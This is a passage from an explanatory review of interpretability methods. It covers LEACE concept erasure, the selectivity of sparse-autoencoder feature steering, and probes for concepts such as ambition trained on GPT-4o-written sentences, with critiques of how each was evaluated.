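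A newer removal method, LEACE, deletes all linearly readable information about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Toker and colleagues tested it on their symptom dataset, where it had an error of 0.65 and an order score of 0.46, compared with 0.36 and 0.75 for the best matching method. Removing a symptom from the activations therefore poorly approximated the effect of writing the post without it.

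### Features that identify one concept and move several

Changing one concept in the activations should leave the others unchanged. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with about 382,000 generated training sentences, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

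Besides probes, Mueller and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Probes identified the concepts best, and their performance stayed steady until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed 0.5. Most autoencoder features tracked only one concept, although recovering a concept fully took about ten features. They therefore expected that raising the main feature for a concept would change that concept and little else.

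They set the feature to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every concept. Selectivity is the change in the target value divided by the sum of the changes in the values of the other three concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across autoencoders and networks. When the target is positive sentiment, the other three concepts have eight values in total, so a selectivity of 0.25 means the target changed only twice as much as those values did on average.

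Raising two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. For example, if the sentiment feature raises the log-odds of "science" by 1 and the science feature raises them by 3, raising both adds about 4. The sentiment feature still affects the domain even though the two features don't interact, so a lack of interaction doesn't mean that each feature controls only its own concept.

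These steering results are for autoencoder features, so they do not show how selective a CAV would be. Five times the normal maximum is also an extreme setting. The measurements depend on the last-layer probes, too. If the probe for "science" responds partly to positive wording, it will show a change in domain when only the sentiment has changed. Having people label text that the steered network writes would be a more direct test.

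### Training and test sentences from the same writer

Language models make it easy to produce labelled texts for probes, but a probe can learn the generating model's style instead of the concept. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy to the activations of seven language models. GPT-4o wrote the examples in pairs with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. In a pair for ambition, one person announces that they aim to reach a million followers, while another needs the followers to see something. GPT-4o also labelled the results, using instructions the researchers had refined until its labels matched human labels more than 90% of the time.

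The probe for ambition reached 92% accuracy on Llama-3-8B. A probe given only the average of the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the words before the network processes them) still reached 87%. This average contains no information about word order, so word choice alone accounts for most of the accuracy.

Abdelwahab and colleagues ran controls with randomised inputs and labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Accuracy would also fall for a probe that had learned only GPT-4o's typical word choices, because shuffled labels no longer match the words. The researchers warn that test accuracy "may be slightly misleading", since the training and test examples come from the same model and the same prompt.

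"Slightly" may be too mild. If GPT-4o used a word such as "aim" or "goal" in 87% of its ambitious sentences and 13% of the others, a probe that detects only these words would be right 87% of the time on both training and test data. If people used them in 30% of ambitious sentences and 10% of others, the same probe would be right only 60% of the time on human writing, or (30% + 90%) / 2. Keeping related texts in the same part of the data, as CEBaB does, would not prevent this, because GPT-4o would still have written both the training and test texts.

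They also tried the probes on 50 longer stories per concept, in which only two of the 32 sentences express the concept. The probe's average output was above 0.5 in those two sentences and below 0.5 elsewhere, which suggests that it can detect where a concept appears in a longer text. But a language model wrote these stories too, and they were filtered with the same GPT-4o classifier that had labelled the training examples. The stories therefore test the probe on a new format more than on text from a new source. Testing the probes on a few hundred sentences written and labelled by people would show how close they come to 92% there.
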